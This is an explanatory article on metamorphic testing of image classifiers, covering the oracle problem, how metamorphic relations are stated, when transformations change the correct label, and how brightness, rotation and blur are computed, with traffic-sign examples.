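# Metamorphic testing of image classifiers under brightness, rotation and blur

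## What a metamorphic test of an image classifier does

Metamorphic testing is a way to check a program when nobody has the correct output to compare against. The tester runs the program on two or more related inputs and checks the outputs against a rule for how they should be related, called a metamorphic relation. For an image classifier, the second input is usually a copy of the first made slightly brighter, rotated by a few degrees or slightly blurred, and the rule is usually that the predicted class stays the same.

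### What goes in and what comes out

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. It takes the picture's pixels as input. A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high is 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, usually on a scale from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright). The classifier outputs a score for every class and predicts the class with the highest score. The rules that turn pixels into scores come from training rather than from a programmer. Training fits the classifier's internal numbers to example images that people have labelled by class.

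An image classifier might, for example, take pictures from a camera in a car and output the type of traffic sign in each. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, describe the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a dataset on which many such classifiers have competed. They filmed about ten hours of driving on German roads and cut the signs out of the video. After thinning out near-duplicates, they had 51,840 images in 43 classes. The smallest sign measures 15 by 15 pixels and the largest 222 by 193. About a quarter of the images (12,630) form a test set that the classifier does not see in training, and all pictures of the same physical sign are in the same set.

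Test accuracy is the share of test images on which the prediction matches the recorded class. *Traffic sign recognition with multi-scale convolutional networks* (Sermanet and LeCun, 2011) describes a neural network that reached 98.97% in the first phase of the competition, using 32 by 32 colour images. People scored 98.81%.

These figures are high, but they hold for pictures like those in the test set. The filming took place in daytime, in March, October and November. The pictures still vary a good deal, because distant signs come out coarse, the car's motion smears close ones, and the light can change as the car drives past. But these effects are mixed together in uncontrolled amounts, so we can't tell from an accuracy of 98.97% whether the classifier would still get a particular speed-limit sign right if the sun had been a little stronger.

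### The oracle problem

In software testing, a test oracle is whatever supplies the correct output for a given input. The recorded classes are an oracle for the 12,630 test images, but there is none for the next picture from the car's camera. This is an example of the oracle problem, in which the correct output is unavailable or impractical to obtain for most inputs a program will receive.

Having a person label each new picture takes a lot of work. The ten hours of video behind the benchmark contained 144,769 sign images before the thinning, and somebody had to label them all. Stallkamp and colleagues used only one volunteer to measure individual performance on the full test set, because the work is so tedious. Human oracles also make mistakes. At 98.81% accuracy, they get roughly one clipped sign in 84 wrong.

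The difficulty of testing a program without knowing the right answer is older than neural networks. *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (Xie, Ho and colleagues, 2010) traces it to Elaine Weyuker, who wrote in 1982 about "non-testable programs", which people write because they do not have the answer yet. *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) adds a complication specific to learned classifiers. Even when a tester knows the right answer, one wrong classification does not justify a bug report, since nobody expects 100% accuracy.

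A sine function is the simplest place to see the way round. Suppose a program computes sin x to 1,000 decimal places, an example that *A Formal and Quantifiable Log Analysis Framework for Test Driving* uses to illustrate a missing oracle. No tester can check the digits for x = 1.2 by hand. Every tester can, however, rely on the identity

$$\sin(\pi - x) = \sin x.$$

So the tester runs the program on 1.2, runs it again on π − 1.2 (about 1.9416), and compares the results. If they differ by more than rounding can explain, at least one is wrong, and the tester has found a fault without knowing the sine of 1.2.

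Images have no such identities, but they have something close. Spieker and Gotlieb (2019) argue in *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* that even when the class of a new image is unknown, there are usually ways to change the image without changing its class. A photograph of a 50 km/h sign still shows a 50 km/h sign after it is brightened slightly, and a tester can be confident of this without knowing that the sign reads 50.

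### One test from start to finish

The test begins with a source image, here a photograph of a speed-limit sign. The image doesn't need a label. The tester runs the classifier on it and records the prediction, say "50 km/h" with a score of 0.93.

The tester then transforms the image by adding 20 to every pixel value, capping the results at 255. Here 20 is the transformation parameter, which sets how strong the change is. The result, called the follow-up image, shows the same sign in the same frame but slightly lighter.

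The tester then runs the same classifier, unchanged, on the follow-up image and compares the two predictions. Suppose the second is "50 km/h" again, now with a score of 0.71. The test passes because the relation concerns only the predicted class, which has not changed. The drop in score may still interest the tester. If the second prediction were "80 km/h", the pair would violate the relation. Such a mistake is plausible because speed-limit signs look much alike apart from the digits.

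One source image can yield many follow-up images, because the tester can vary both the transformation and its parameter. This is a large part of the method's appeal, since labelling as many images by hand would take a lot of work. In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) made 70,000 new road images from 1,000 by applying seven transformations at ten settings each.

### What a pass leaves open

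A pass means that the two predictions agree. They may agree on the wrong class. If the sign in the photograph really is a 50 km/h sign, these are the possible outcomes:

| Prediction on source image | Prediction on follow-up image | Verdict | Against the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | pass | right both times |
| 80 | 80 | pass | wrong both times |
| 50 | 80 | violation | wrong on the brightened image |
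| 80 | 50 | violation | wrong on the original |
| 80 | 30 | violation | wrong both times |

Without a label the tester sees only the first three columns. The first two rows are then indistinguishable from one another, apart from the class that the classifier happened to output. A violation carries more information, since one sign cannot belong to two classes and at least one prediction must be wrong, but it does not reveal which. (All of this assumes that the brightening really did leave the class alone.)

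A classifier that outputs "50 km/h" for every picture passes every test of this kind, although its accuracy on the benchmark would be well under 10%. The sine test has the same weakness, because a program that always returns 0 satisfies sin(π − x) = sin x.

Adding relations catches more faults, but not all of them. *DeepRoad* (2018) lists two more for the sine, sin(−x) = −sin x and sin(x + 2π) = sin x. A faulty program that returns the true sine plus 0.1 passes the π − x test but fails the first of these, because flipping the sign of x does not flip the sign of the extra 0.1. The program that always returns 0 still passes all three. Spieker and Gotlieb call metamorphic relations partial properties, meaning that a violation is evidence of a fault but a pass only raises confidence. They note that this is also true of software testing in general.

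The word "fault" is less clear for a learned classifier than for the sine program, where a failure means somebody made a mistake in the code. If the sign classifier's prediction changes after a slight brightening, the code may be correct and the training pictures too few or too uniform. The violation therefore shows that a prediction is wrong, but not what caused it.

### From shortest paths to road scenes

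Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the method in a 1998 technical report, *Metamorphic Testing*. They observed that testers study the tests that expose an error but usually do nothing further with the ones that do not. Testers can still build further tests from the input and output of a test that finds no error. The report called the approach metamorphic because the new test cases evolve from the old ones. The names "source" and "follow-up" came into use later.

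One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a path is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest distance must be the same in either direction, so the tester can swap the end points, run the program again and compare the results. Another example is a program for solving simultaneous equations. Given three equations in three unknowns, it returned the correct solution, which substitution into the equations would have confirmed. When Chen and colleagues swapped the second and third equations, which cannot change the solution, the program reported that no solution existed. One variable in the code had the wrong starting value, which had not affected the first result.

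Machine learning was a natural next field because its programs often lack an oracle. *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (2008), a Columbia University report, lists properties of learning algorithms from which testers could derive relations. Xie and colleagues then worked out relations for two standard classification methods and applied them to Weka, a widely used collection of machine-learning programs. Their relations mostly change the training data. For instance, if the tester consistently renames the classes in the training examples, the classifier should predict the renamed class. This work tested the code that does the learning, and Dwarakanath and colleagues did the same for image classifiers in 2018. In one of their relations, the tester shuffles the pixels of all training and test images in the same way, retrains the classifier and expects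 identical predictions. The shuffled images look like noise to a person, but this doesn't matter because the test checks whether the program carries out its algorithm correctly.

Brightening a photograph tests how the finished classifier copes with conditions on the road. This use of image transformations took hold around 2018 and came from work on self-driving cars. In a paper at a software-engineering conference that year, Tian and colleagues tested three neural networks that had placed well in a public driving challenge, altering the camera images with nine transformations, including brightness, rotation and blur. The networks output a continuous steering angle, and a car can safely tolerate small differences in it, so requiring identical outputs would have raised many false alarms. The paper therefore allows a margin, measured from the angle recorded for the original image. The tester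 has to label the original images but not the altered ones. A classifier's output is simpler to compare, because two predicted classes are either the same or different.

*DeepRoad* later simulated more elaborate weather. According to the review *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), it used a generative network, which learns to produce realistic pictures, to turn fine-weather road scenes into snowy and rainy ones that simple geometric transformations cannot imitate. In 2019, Spieker and Gotlieb used image transformations to test ready-made image classifiers.

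Metamorphic testing is now routine enough to be used outside autonomous driving. *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) applies several geometric transformations at once to the images that underwater robots use. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) tests image search, where an edited query image should return results of the same category as the original. The term is also used more loosely now. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) treats blur and brightness changes as metamorphic relations, but its score counts a prediction as a success only when it matches the recorded class, so it needs the labels that the original method was designed to work without.

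### Two questions behind every verdict

The change must be large enough to test the classifier but small enough that the correct answer can still be determined. Adding 1 to each pixel value alters a photograph so little that almost any classifier will pass, while adding 255 turns every pixel white, so no prediction can count as a mistake. Tian and colleagues faced this problem when they rotated images in steps of 3 degrees, up to 30. They write that after a 30-degree rotation, it is hard to define the correct steering angle automatically without knowing what the picture shows. They restricted their bug reports to transformations, such as small rotations, that should barely change the correct angle.

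Sometimes the correct output changes with the input. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) gives the example of a program that searches medical images for lesions. If the tester enlarges the image by adding a separate region, the program should report everything it found before, and possibly more. Rotation can also change the correct label of a traffic sign. The German "keep right" sign is a blue disc with a white arrow pointing down and to the right. If the image is rotated 90 degrees clockwise, the arrow points down and to the left, which is the sign for "keep left". A test that requires an unchanged prediction would wrongly pass a classifier that still predicted "keep right".

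## Stating the relation and deciding whether the prediction should stay fixed

The speed-limit test above does not specify details such as which photographs it applies to and how much brightening it covers. A tester has to specify them before anyone else can repeat the test and get the same verdict. A metamorphic relation for an image classifier therefore has four parts: the source images it covers, the transformation, the range of the transformation parameter and the condition on the outputs.

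### The four parts

In its most general form, a relation is a set of permitted combinations of inputs and outputs, which is how Spieker and Gotlieb define it. Any combination outside the set is a violation. For images it is easier to write the parts separately. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, write T(x; c) for the image that a transformation T makes from an image x when its parameter is c, and C for the set of values that c may take. If f(x) is the class to which the classifier gives the highest score and S is the set of source images, the usual relation is

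$$f(T(x;c)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } c \in C \text{ and every } x \in S.$$

For the sign classifier, S might be daytime photographs of single signs, T might add c to every pixel value, as before, and C might run from −20 to 20. One value of c that changes the prediction on one photograph is enough to refute the formula, but confirming it is much harder because it covers every value in the range. Pei and colleagues call a classifier "locally safe" on an image if the condition holds for every c on that image, and they check this by enumerating every distinct image the range can produce. A classifier is "globally safe" if it is locally safe on every possible image, which is far harder to establish.

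The source images are the easiest part of the relation to forget. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues build a requirement from only a transformation, a range and a note of how each output should respond. But a range of c that is harmless for one set of photographs may be too wide for another. Suppose the darkest pixels on a sign have the value 20 and the lightest 90. Adding 60 shifts them to 80 and 150, so the contrast is unchanged. In an overexposed photograph where the values run from 180 to 250, adding 60 gives 240 and 255, the maximum, so the difference shrinks from 70 to 15 and the digits nearly vanish.

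Once the four parts are fixed, the tester can reuse them. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes writing a relation as a one-time effort, after which the tester can use it to check any number of automatically generated pairs.

### What the outputs must do

"Same top class" is the most common condition on the outputs. Pei and colleagues also define a looser one, which they call k-safe. The new top class only has to be among the k classes that scored highest on the original image:

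$$f(T(x;c),1) \subseteq f(x,k) \quad \text{for every } c \in C,$$

where f(x, k) is the set of the k highest-scoring classes. With k = 1 this is the same-class condition again. A larger k makes sense when the list of classes contains near-duplicates, such as several breeds of terrier. It is a poor choice for traffic signs, since the runner-up to "50 km/h" is likely to be another speed limit, and that is the confusion the tester most wants to catch.

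A tester can also limit how far a score may move. If p(x) is the score that the classifier gives on image x to the class it originally predicted, the condition is

$$|p(T(x;c)) - p(x)| \le t.$$

Pei and colleagues use a condition of this form for steering angles. It is neither stricter nor looser than the same-class condition, as two invented pairs show:

| Condition | 50 km/h at 0.93 becomes 50 km/h at 0.71 | 50 km/h at 0.48 and 80 km/h at 0.45 become 0.44 and 0.49 |
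|---|---|---|
| Same top class | pass | violation |
| New top class within the old top two | pass | pass |
| Score of the original class moves by at most 0.15 | violation | pass |

The right choice depends on what the car does with the output. If it acts on the class alone, a falling score does no harm until the class changes. If it ignores the camera whenever the score is below 0.8, the pair in the middle column matters even though the class stays the same.

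A fixed limit t allows the same change in score for a barely visible brightening as for a strong one. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) discusses an alternative called Lipschitz robustness, which lets the output change by at most a constant L times the change in the input. If L is 0.01 per unit of brightness, the score may change by up to 0.02 when the image is brightened by 2, and by up to 0.2 when it is brightened by 20. Developers who want to train a network for a stable class also have to use a condition on the scores, because training adjusts the network by following slopes, and the step of picking the highest-scoring class has no useful slope.

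All of these conditions ask for the output to stay the same or nearly so, a property called invariance. For some outputs that would be wrong. An object detector outputs a class for each object it finds and also a bounding box, a rectangle around the object. If the tester mirrors a picture 640 pixels wide, a box that ran from column 100 to column 180 should now run from column 460 to column 540. This is equivariance, in which the output changes along with the input in a prescribed way:

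$$f(T(x;c)) = T'(f(x);c).$$

T′ is the change the output should undergo, and invariance is the special case in which T′ leaves the output unchanged. One detector can need both invariance and relations in which the output changes. In their earlier paper, Hu and colleagues require that when an object moves within the picture, its box moves by a corresponding amount while the box's size and the object's class stay fixed. The detector must also find the same set of objects as before. They added imperceptible noise to a street scene and ran the YOLO v4 detector on it. The detector now labelled a sign as a traffic light. It also found a car it had missed in the original, which is an improvement but still violates the relation.

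Requiring exact equivariance of a predicted box is usually too strict. Spieker and Gotlieb scored their detector against recorded boxes on the original and the transformed images, and counted a failure only if its average precision, a score from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.05. Their detection test therefore needs labelled images, unlike their classification test.

### Prediction preservation and correctness preservation

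The formula for "same top class" fails if the prediction changes on even one image. Few real classifiers could meet it over a wide range, so a tester may prefer a requirement on averages. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) define two such requirements in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. Both apply to follow-up images whose visible change stays within a limit. Hu and colleagues set that limit with an experiment on how much change makes people's own answers worse.

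Correctness preservation compares accuracy. Let f\* be the true class, P the distribution of original images, P_t the distribution of transformed images within the limit t, and m the accuracy. The requirement is

$$m(f, f^*, P_t) \ge m(f, f^*, P).$$

Under this relation, the classifier must be right at least as often on the transformed images as on the originals. Checking it requires labels, because accuracy depends on the true classes.

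Prediction preservation compares the classifier with itself. Let d be 0 if the classifier gives both images of a pair the same class and 1 if it does not. The similarity s is 1 minus the average of d, which is simply the share of pairs with unchanged predictions. If Q_t is the distribution of pairs within the limit, the requirement is

$$s(f, Q_t) \ge s(f, Q_\varepsilon).$$

Q_ε contains only the pairs with the smallest visible changes. Hu and colleagues need this baseline because an image compared with itself always scores 1, and a classifier may be unable to match that on any transformed image. So they require larger changes within the limit to preserve the prediction as often as the smallest visible ones do. The formula doesn't use the true class, so the tester can use unlabelled images.

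A classifier can meet one requirement and fail the other on the same pictures. In an example from the paper, ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, classifies three photographs and six brightness-altered versions of them. It is right on one of the three photographs and two of the six altered versions, so its accuracy is 33% on both sets and it meets correctness preservation. But it keeps its prediction on only five of the six altered versions, compared with all three of the least altered ones, so it fails prediction preservation. Because accuracy stayed the same, the one prediction that changed must have gone from one wrong class to another.

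In a larger sample, more predictions can change without affecting accuracy. Suppose a sign classifier is right on 90 photographs out of 100, and brightening them corrects the ten wrong predictions but makes ten of the correct ones wrong. Accuracy is still 90%, although a fifth of the predictions have changed. A tester with labels therefore has good reason to check both accuracy and whether each prediction stays the same.

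The classifier that predicts "50 km/h" for every image meets the correctness-preservation requirement as well as the other one, even though correctness preservation uses labels, because its accuracy is equally poor before and after the brightening. The robustness score of Arif and colleagues does expose this classifier, because it involves no comparison with the original images.

### When the correct answer changes

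Every condition that asks for an unchanged class assumes that the transformation is label-preserving. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, state the assumption precisely. If o(x) is the class that an ideal judge gives to image x, then a change Δ is a "nuisance" when

$$o(x + \Delta) = o(x)$$

and "semantic" when the two differ. The definition mentions the judge and the image but not the classifier, so looking at the classifier's behaviour can't settle which kind of change the tester has made. Someone has to know the task.

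A handwritten 6 rotated by 10 degrees is still a 6, but rotated by 180 degrees it is a 9. If the relation required the same prediction at every angle, a digit classifier would fail the test for correctly reading the 9. The tester could limit rotations to well below 180 degrees, or add an equivariant relation for 180-degree rotations, where the expected prediction changes from 6 to 9 and from 9 to 6.

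The "keep right" sign, which turns into "keep left" after a quarter turn clockwise, needs the same treatment. Halfway through the turn, the arrow points straight down and the picture shows neither sign. The tester can require "keep right" for small angles and "keep left" for angles close to 90 degrees, but neither answer is correct in between. The tester therefore has to choose the range of the parameter and the condition on the output together.

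Whether darkening a picture should change the prediction depends on what the classifier is supposed to detect. Darkening a daytime picture does not turn one object into another, so the sign classifier should go on reading 50 km/h for as long as the digits are visible. But a classifier that sorts a car's camera pictures into day and night is supposed to detect the amount of light, so it should change its answer once the same picture is dark enough.

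Blur also changes the correct label for a classifier that checks whether the camera is in focus. A blurred picture of a sign still shows the same sign, so the sign classifier's prediction should stay fixed, but the focus checker's should change. If the focus checker still predicts "sharp" under heavy blur, it is wrong, yet a tester who had copied the sign classifier's relation would record a pass.

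No list of label-preserving transformations holds for all image classifiers. Hu and colleagues say their data on people's tolerance is specific to a task, an image distribution and a class of transformations. Arif and colleagues conclude that whether an altered input is still plausible depends on the data set, the transformations and their strengths, and the application.

### One range for every class

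In the day and night example, darkening also preserves the label of a night picture at any strength, but that of a day picture only up to a point. The reverse is true of brightening. Rotation affects digits differently, since a half turn leaves a 0 or an 8 unchanged, swaps 6 and 9, and turns a 4 into a shape that is not a digit. The "no vehicles" traffic sign, a white disc with a red rim and nothing inside it, looks the same at every angle.

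Spieker and Gotlieb measured how much the effect of a transformation varies by class. They tested a small network, SqueezeNet, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs with 1,000 test images in each of ten classes. These are some of the shares of images that it classified wrongly after the change:

| Transformation | Lower rate | Higher rate | Average over ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
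| Upside-down flip | airplane, 14.9% | horse, 92.4% | 51.1% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees | cat, 17.7% | deer, 69.0% | 40.4% |
| Conversion to grey | airplane, 4.7% | bird, 28.1% | 12.1% |

These are errors of the classifier, since the correct label for a horse is still "horse" when the image is upside down. The rates also show that an average over classes can be unrepresentative of almost every class. Spieker and Gotlieb point out that some objects nearly always appear the right way up, while airplanes and frogs turn up in more varied positions. Whether it is fair to require a classifier to recognise an upside-down horse depends on whether it will ever encounter one in use.

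A single range for all classes can therefore be too wide for some and too narrow for others. A range wide enough to test the "no vehicles" sign thoroughly would rotate "keep right" to angles where it means something else, while a range narrow enough for "keep right" would omit most of the possible tests of "no vehicles". Setting a separate range for each class would solve this, but the tester would have to know the class of every source image, which the method was meant to avoid. Using the predicted class instead is risky because if the classifier mistakes a "keep right" sign for "no vehicles", the tester will rotate it through the full circle and expect the prediction to stay the same. With unlabelled images, the cautious choice is the range that is valid for every class that might occur, even though it tests some classes only lightly.

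### Classifiers that ignore too much

A classifier can pass a test for an unchanged prediction because it ignores things that matter. Jacobsen and colleagues argue that deep networks have this defect as well as the better-known one of reacting to irrelevant changes. They built a network that discards no information, so that they could run its computation backwards from output to image. They then combined the class scores from one photograph with the rest of the network's information from a photograph of something else, and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same scores on all 1,000 classes as the first. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of ResNet18, a common network, and a search by gradual adjustment produced the same failure in a conventional network. Such pictures have to be constructed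 deliberately, so they are weak evidence of how often the failure would occur with ordinary photographs.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, apply the objection more directly to the choice of a range. They tested a network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For 87% of the test images, the network's prediction was correct and mathematically guaranteed to stay the same as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits within that limit to make them look like different digits, then asked 40 people to read them. On 100 images altered by a program, the network gave the original digit 96% of the time, but its prediction matched the people's answer on only 63%. On 50 images edited by hand by one of the researchers, it matched their answer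 on 12%.

The guarantee was mathematically sound, but its range was too wide because it contained other digits. A test for unchanged predictions over that range would have passed nearly every one of these pairs. The paper also found that networks trained to withstand larger changes did worse on such images. Among the altered digits that people now read differently, an ordinary network agreed with the people on 51%, and a network designed to withstand pixel changes agreed on 8%.

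A better measure of distance between images won't fully solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues consider a measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. They prove that building one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because anyone with such a measure could classify a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

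For brightness, rotation and blur the objection is weaker but still applies. A tester who adds the same number to every pixel can at worst wash the digit out, whereas an attacker who may change each pixel separately can draw a 5 over a 3. Rotation is riskier because it can carry an image into another class, as with the 6, but the tester can usually see where that happens and stop. Some evidence also supports training for invariances that really hold. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the training, their networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, although those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended network.

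### Tests that require a change

A practical solution is to add relations that a classifier fails if its prediction stays the same. Specifying only the direction of change is not enough. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (2026) gives a rule for models that make predictions from hospital records. When a record is changed, for example by making the patient ten years older, the output may rise, or fall by no more than a small tolerance, so a model that ignores age altogether passes.

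Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations*, pair two relations that pull in opposite directions. (This is a different Tian from the author of *DeepTest*.) If D is a distance between two outputs, x_b is the image with its background altered and x_o is the image with its object removed, they require

$$D(f(x), f(x_b)) \le \Delta_p \quad \text{and} \quad D(f(x), f(x_o)) \ge \Delta_r,$$

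where the two thresholds Δ_p and Δ_r are for the tester to set. A classifier that always gives the same output satisfies the left-hand condition perfectly and fails the right-hand one on every image.

For removed objects, the distance combines the fall in the true class's score, from p to p′, with its fall in the ranking of classes, from place j to place j′:

$$D = \frac{\max(0,\,p-p')}{p} \cdot \max\!\left(0,\,\frac{1}{j}-\frac{1}{j'}\right).$$

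If "50 km/h" drops from 0.9 and first place to 0.09 and fourth place after the tester paints over the sign, D is 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675. If it drops to 0.2 but stays first, the second factor is zero and so is D, however low the confidence. This is a harsh test for a classifier with no "none of these" class, which has to rank some sign first even when the image shows a blank wall. The later journal version, *To what extent do DNN-based image classification models make unreliable inferences?* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2021), accepts either a different label or the same label with less certainty.

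In the 2019 work, more than 5.3% of the correct predictions by ten image classifiers (those with the correct class among the top five) were found to rest on features outside the object. The 2021 article reports the precision of such findings, meaning the share that were justified. For classifiers that give each image one label, precision was 96.4% for the relation that requires the label to stay the same after a change to irrelevant features, but only 64.1% for the relation that requires it to change after damage to the object. Roughly one in three alarms from the second relation was therefore false. One likely reason is that it is hard to tell when enough of an object has been removed. A 50 km/h sign with half a digit missing may still be readable, in which case the classifier is right to keep the same label.

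## How brightness, rotation and blur are computed

"Slightly brighter" can mean several calculations, so two testers can produce different follow-up images from the same photograph. The relation therefore needs an exact formula for the transformation T. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* calls changes to pixel values photometric and changes to pixel positions geometric. Brightness is photometric and rotation is geometric. Blur computes each new pixel from a patch of neighbouring pixels.

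### Brightness

The speed-limit test brightened its image by adding an offset b to every pixel value I. A tester can also multiply every value by a gain g, or apply gamma correction, which scales the value to lie between 0 and 1 and raises it to a power γ:

$$I' = I + b, \qquad I' = g\,I, \qquad I' = 255\left(\frac{I}{255}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

The settings in this table all take a mid-grey pixel from 100 to 140, but they treat darker and lighter pixels differently:

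| Original value | Offset, b = 40 | Gain, g = 1.4 | Gamma, γ = 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 28 | 50 |
| 100 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| 200 | 240 | 255 | 218 |
| 230 | 255 | 255 | 239 |

The offset turns a black digit (20) dark grey, while the gain leaves it nearly black. A gain also spreads values apart, so it raises the contrast along with the brightness. You can't tell which formula a tester used from its name alone. Pei and colleagues list multiplication as a change of contrast, but the brightness function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, also multiplies. Gamma correction leaves 0 and 255 unchanged, but lightens the values in between when γ is below 1 and darkens them when γ is above 1.

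The main side effect of the offset and the gain is clipping, the capping at 255 that nearly erased the digits in the overexposed photograph earlier. With an offset of 40, every value from 215 upwards becomes 255, and subtracting 40 afterwards does not restore the lost detail. The result can be worse if the program doesn't clip, because eight-bit numbers wrap round after 255. Adding 40 to 230 then gives 14 instead of 270, and the white field of a sunlit sign goes almost black. The classifier may then fail a test because of a bug in the test program.

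Multiplying pixel values by a gain resembles stronger light on a sign, which multiplies the light that each part reflects. Adding a constant resembles glare or haze, which adds roughly the same amount of light everywhere. The gain only approximates stronger light, because cameras usually store brightness on a nonlinear curve. With a typical exponent of 2.2, doubling the light multiplies the stored value by about 1.37, and a gain of 2 corresponds to about 4.6 times the light.

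In colour pictures, an offset also weakens the colours. If the red rim of a sign has red, green and blue values of 200, 30 and 30, adding 51 to each gives 251, 81 and 81, a paler red. ImageNet-C, a benchmark of digitally altered photographs, avoids this by converting each pixel to hue, saturation and value and adding the offset only to the value, according to the adapted version of its code in YAMLE, a software package for machine-learning experiments. The rim then becomes 251, 38 and 38, the same red but brighter.

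### Rotation

A program that rotates an image usually works backwards. If it took each original pixel and computed where it should go, some positions in the new image would receive no pixel and others would receive two. So the program goes through the positions in the new image and computes where each one came from. For a position (x′, y′), measured from the centre, and an angle θ, the source position is

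$$x = x'\cos\theta + y'\sin\theta, \qquad y = -x'\sin\theta + y'\cos\theta.$$

*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to prove properties of rotated images. The direction of a positive angle is a convention. In PyTorch, a positive angle turns the picture counter-clockwise in the function for plain rotation, but clockwise in a more general function that can also shift and stretch the picture.

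The source position rarely falls exactly on a pixel. For the position 15 pixels to the right of the centre and an angle of 3 degrees, the formula gives (14.98, −0.79). Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel, here the one at (15, −1). Pei and colleagues round in this way, which lets them count the distinct images that a range of angles can produce. Cohen and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which averages the four surrounding pixels and gives closer ones more weight:

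$$I(x,y) = \sum_{k,l} p_{k,l}\,\max(0,1-|x-k|)\,\max(0,1-|y-l|),$$

where p is the value of the original pixel at (k, l). If the pixel at (15, −1) is 200 and the one at (15, 0) is 40, nearest-neighbour interpolation gives 200. Bilinear interpolation gives about 166 if we ignore the very small horizontal shift.

With nearest-neighbour interpolation, PyTorch's default, a 3-degree rotation of a 32-pixel image leaves the central 18 by 18 pixels unchanged, because none of them moves by half a pixel in either direction. Pixels nearer the edge move by a whole pixel. If the digits of a speed limit lie within the central area, the classifier can pass a 3-degree test even though the digits were not rotated. Bilinear interpolation does rotate the digits, but it blurs them slightly. For example, a black line one pixel wide on a white background becomes a mid-grey line two pixels wide if it lands halfway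 between two columns.

Rotation also leaves empty corners, since parts of the new image come from outside the old one. For a square image, the empty share is

$$1 - \frac{2}{1+\sin\theta+\cos\theta}$$

for angles up to 90 degrees, which is 2.5% at 3 degrees, 7.3% at 10 degrees and 15.5% at 30 degrees. The bilinear formula gives 0 for positions well outside the image, so these corners come out black. PyTorch lets the tester choose another fill value or enlarge the frame to hold the whole rotated picture, although enlarging the frame does not remove the empty areas. Some programs mirror the picture at its border instead.

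The tester can also crop the corners away. This reduces a 32-pixel image to about 30 pixels at 3 degrees and 27 at 10 degrees, and the source image has to be cropped equally for a fair comparison. For the sign classifier, it is better to rotate the whole camera frame before cutting out the sign, because real scenery then fills the corners.

### Separating the angle from its side effects

Suppose the classifier outputs "50 km/h" for the source image and "80 km/h" after a 10-degree rotation. The angle may not be to blame, because the program has also resampled the picture and blackened 7.3% of it. A control test adds these side effects without the rotation:

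| Image | Black corners | Resampled | Rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source image | no | no | no |
| Source image with its corners painted black | yes | no | no |
| Source image rotated by 10 degrees and back | yes | twice | no |
| Source image rotated by 10 degrees | yes | once | yes |

If painting the corners black is enough to produce "80 km/h", the tester learns little about tilted signs from the violation. If the prediction stays the same with black corners but changes when the image is rotated and then rotated back, resampling is the likely cause. This evidence is weaker, because the image rotated back has been interpolated twice and has lost more detail than the follow-up image. If only the rotated image changes the prediction, the angle is the most plausible explanation, though it may be acting together with one of the side effects.

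The tester can also eliminate the corner problem by blacking out everything outside the largest centred disc that fits in the image, in both the original and the rotated version. A disc rotated about its centre covers the same area as before, so the black area is identical in both images. This works well for round signs, but it would cut off the tips of a triangular warning sign that filled the frame.

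### Blur

Blurring replaces each pixel by a weighted average of the pixels around it. A small grid of weights called a kernel sets how much each neighbour contributes:

$$I'(i,j) = \sum_{u,v} K(u,v)\, I(i+u,\,j+v), \qquad \sum_{u,v} K(u,v) = 1.$$

The weights add up to 1, so blurring a uniform area leaves it unchanged. The common kernels differ in shape:

| Kernel | Parameter | Weights | What it resembles |
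|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | width w | 1/w² for each pixel in a w by w square | coarse resolution |
| Gaussian | spread σ | proportional to exp(−(u² + v²)/2σ²) | a general loss of sharpness |
| Defocus | radius r | equal inside a disc of radius r | a lens out of focus |
| Motion | length and angle | spread along a line | a moving camera or object |

Blur can change a digit by closing a narrow gap between strokes. For example, a row of pixels that crosses a one-pixel white gap between two dark strokes might have the values 0, 0, 255, 0, 0. Averaging over a width of 3 changes them to 0, 85, 85, 85, 0, and a width of 5 lowers the middle pixel to 51. Once the gaps in a 6 or a 3 have closed, the digit looks much like an 8. Motion blur closes a gap only if the motion crosses it. Motion along the gap leaves most of it open, so the angle matters as much as the length. The YAMLE code picks a random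 angle between −45 and 45 degrees each time it blurs an image, so a tester who wants to repeat a violation has to record the angle or fix the random seed.

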